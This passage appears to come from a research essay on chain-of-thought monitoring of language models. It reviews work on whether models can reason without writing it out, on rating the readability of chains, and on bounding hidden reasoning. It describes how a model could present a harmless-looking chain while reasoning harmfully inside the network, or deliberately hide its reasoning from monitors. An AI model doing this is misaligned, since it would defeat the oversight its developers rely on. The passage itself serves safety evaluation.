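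The distinction between what a model can do with and without written reasoning matters a great deal for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues argue for reading chains of thought on the assumption that difficult tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, and that people can by default understand what it writes. If a model can do a task without writing, its chain of thought may look harmless while harmful reasoning takes place inside the network. Monitors can still catch some misbehaviour on such tasks, but a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety.

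Developers therefore need to know the most that a model can do with no reasoning tokens, which again means searching for the best conditions, including repeats and filler. Korbak and colleagues call for such tests on reasoning-heavy and agentic tasks. They also want developers to publish evaluations of how well monitoring works in their system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a relevant figure, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the model's time horizon in competition mathematics without reasoning. The estimate is sharply higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a concern for anyone who relies on monitoring.

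Studying the chains themselves cannot replace these tests. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether the chain contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both. But a model can write a complete and readable chain for a problem it could have solved without one, so a high rating describes what the model does by default, not what it would have to do if it were trying to hide something. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their ratings alongside tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

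Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems that can carry out long series of dependent steps but can do little of this out of sight. They use the model's architecture to calculate an upper limit on this hidden reasoning. Direct-answer tests give a lower limit, but the two are hard to compare because the upper limit is measured in elementary operations and the lower in solved problems.
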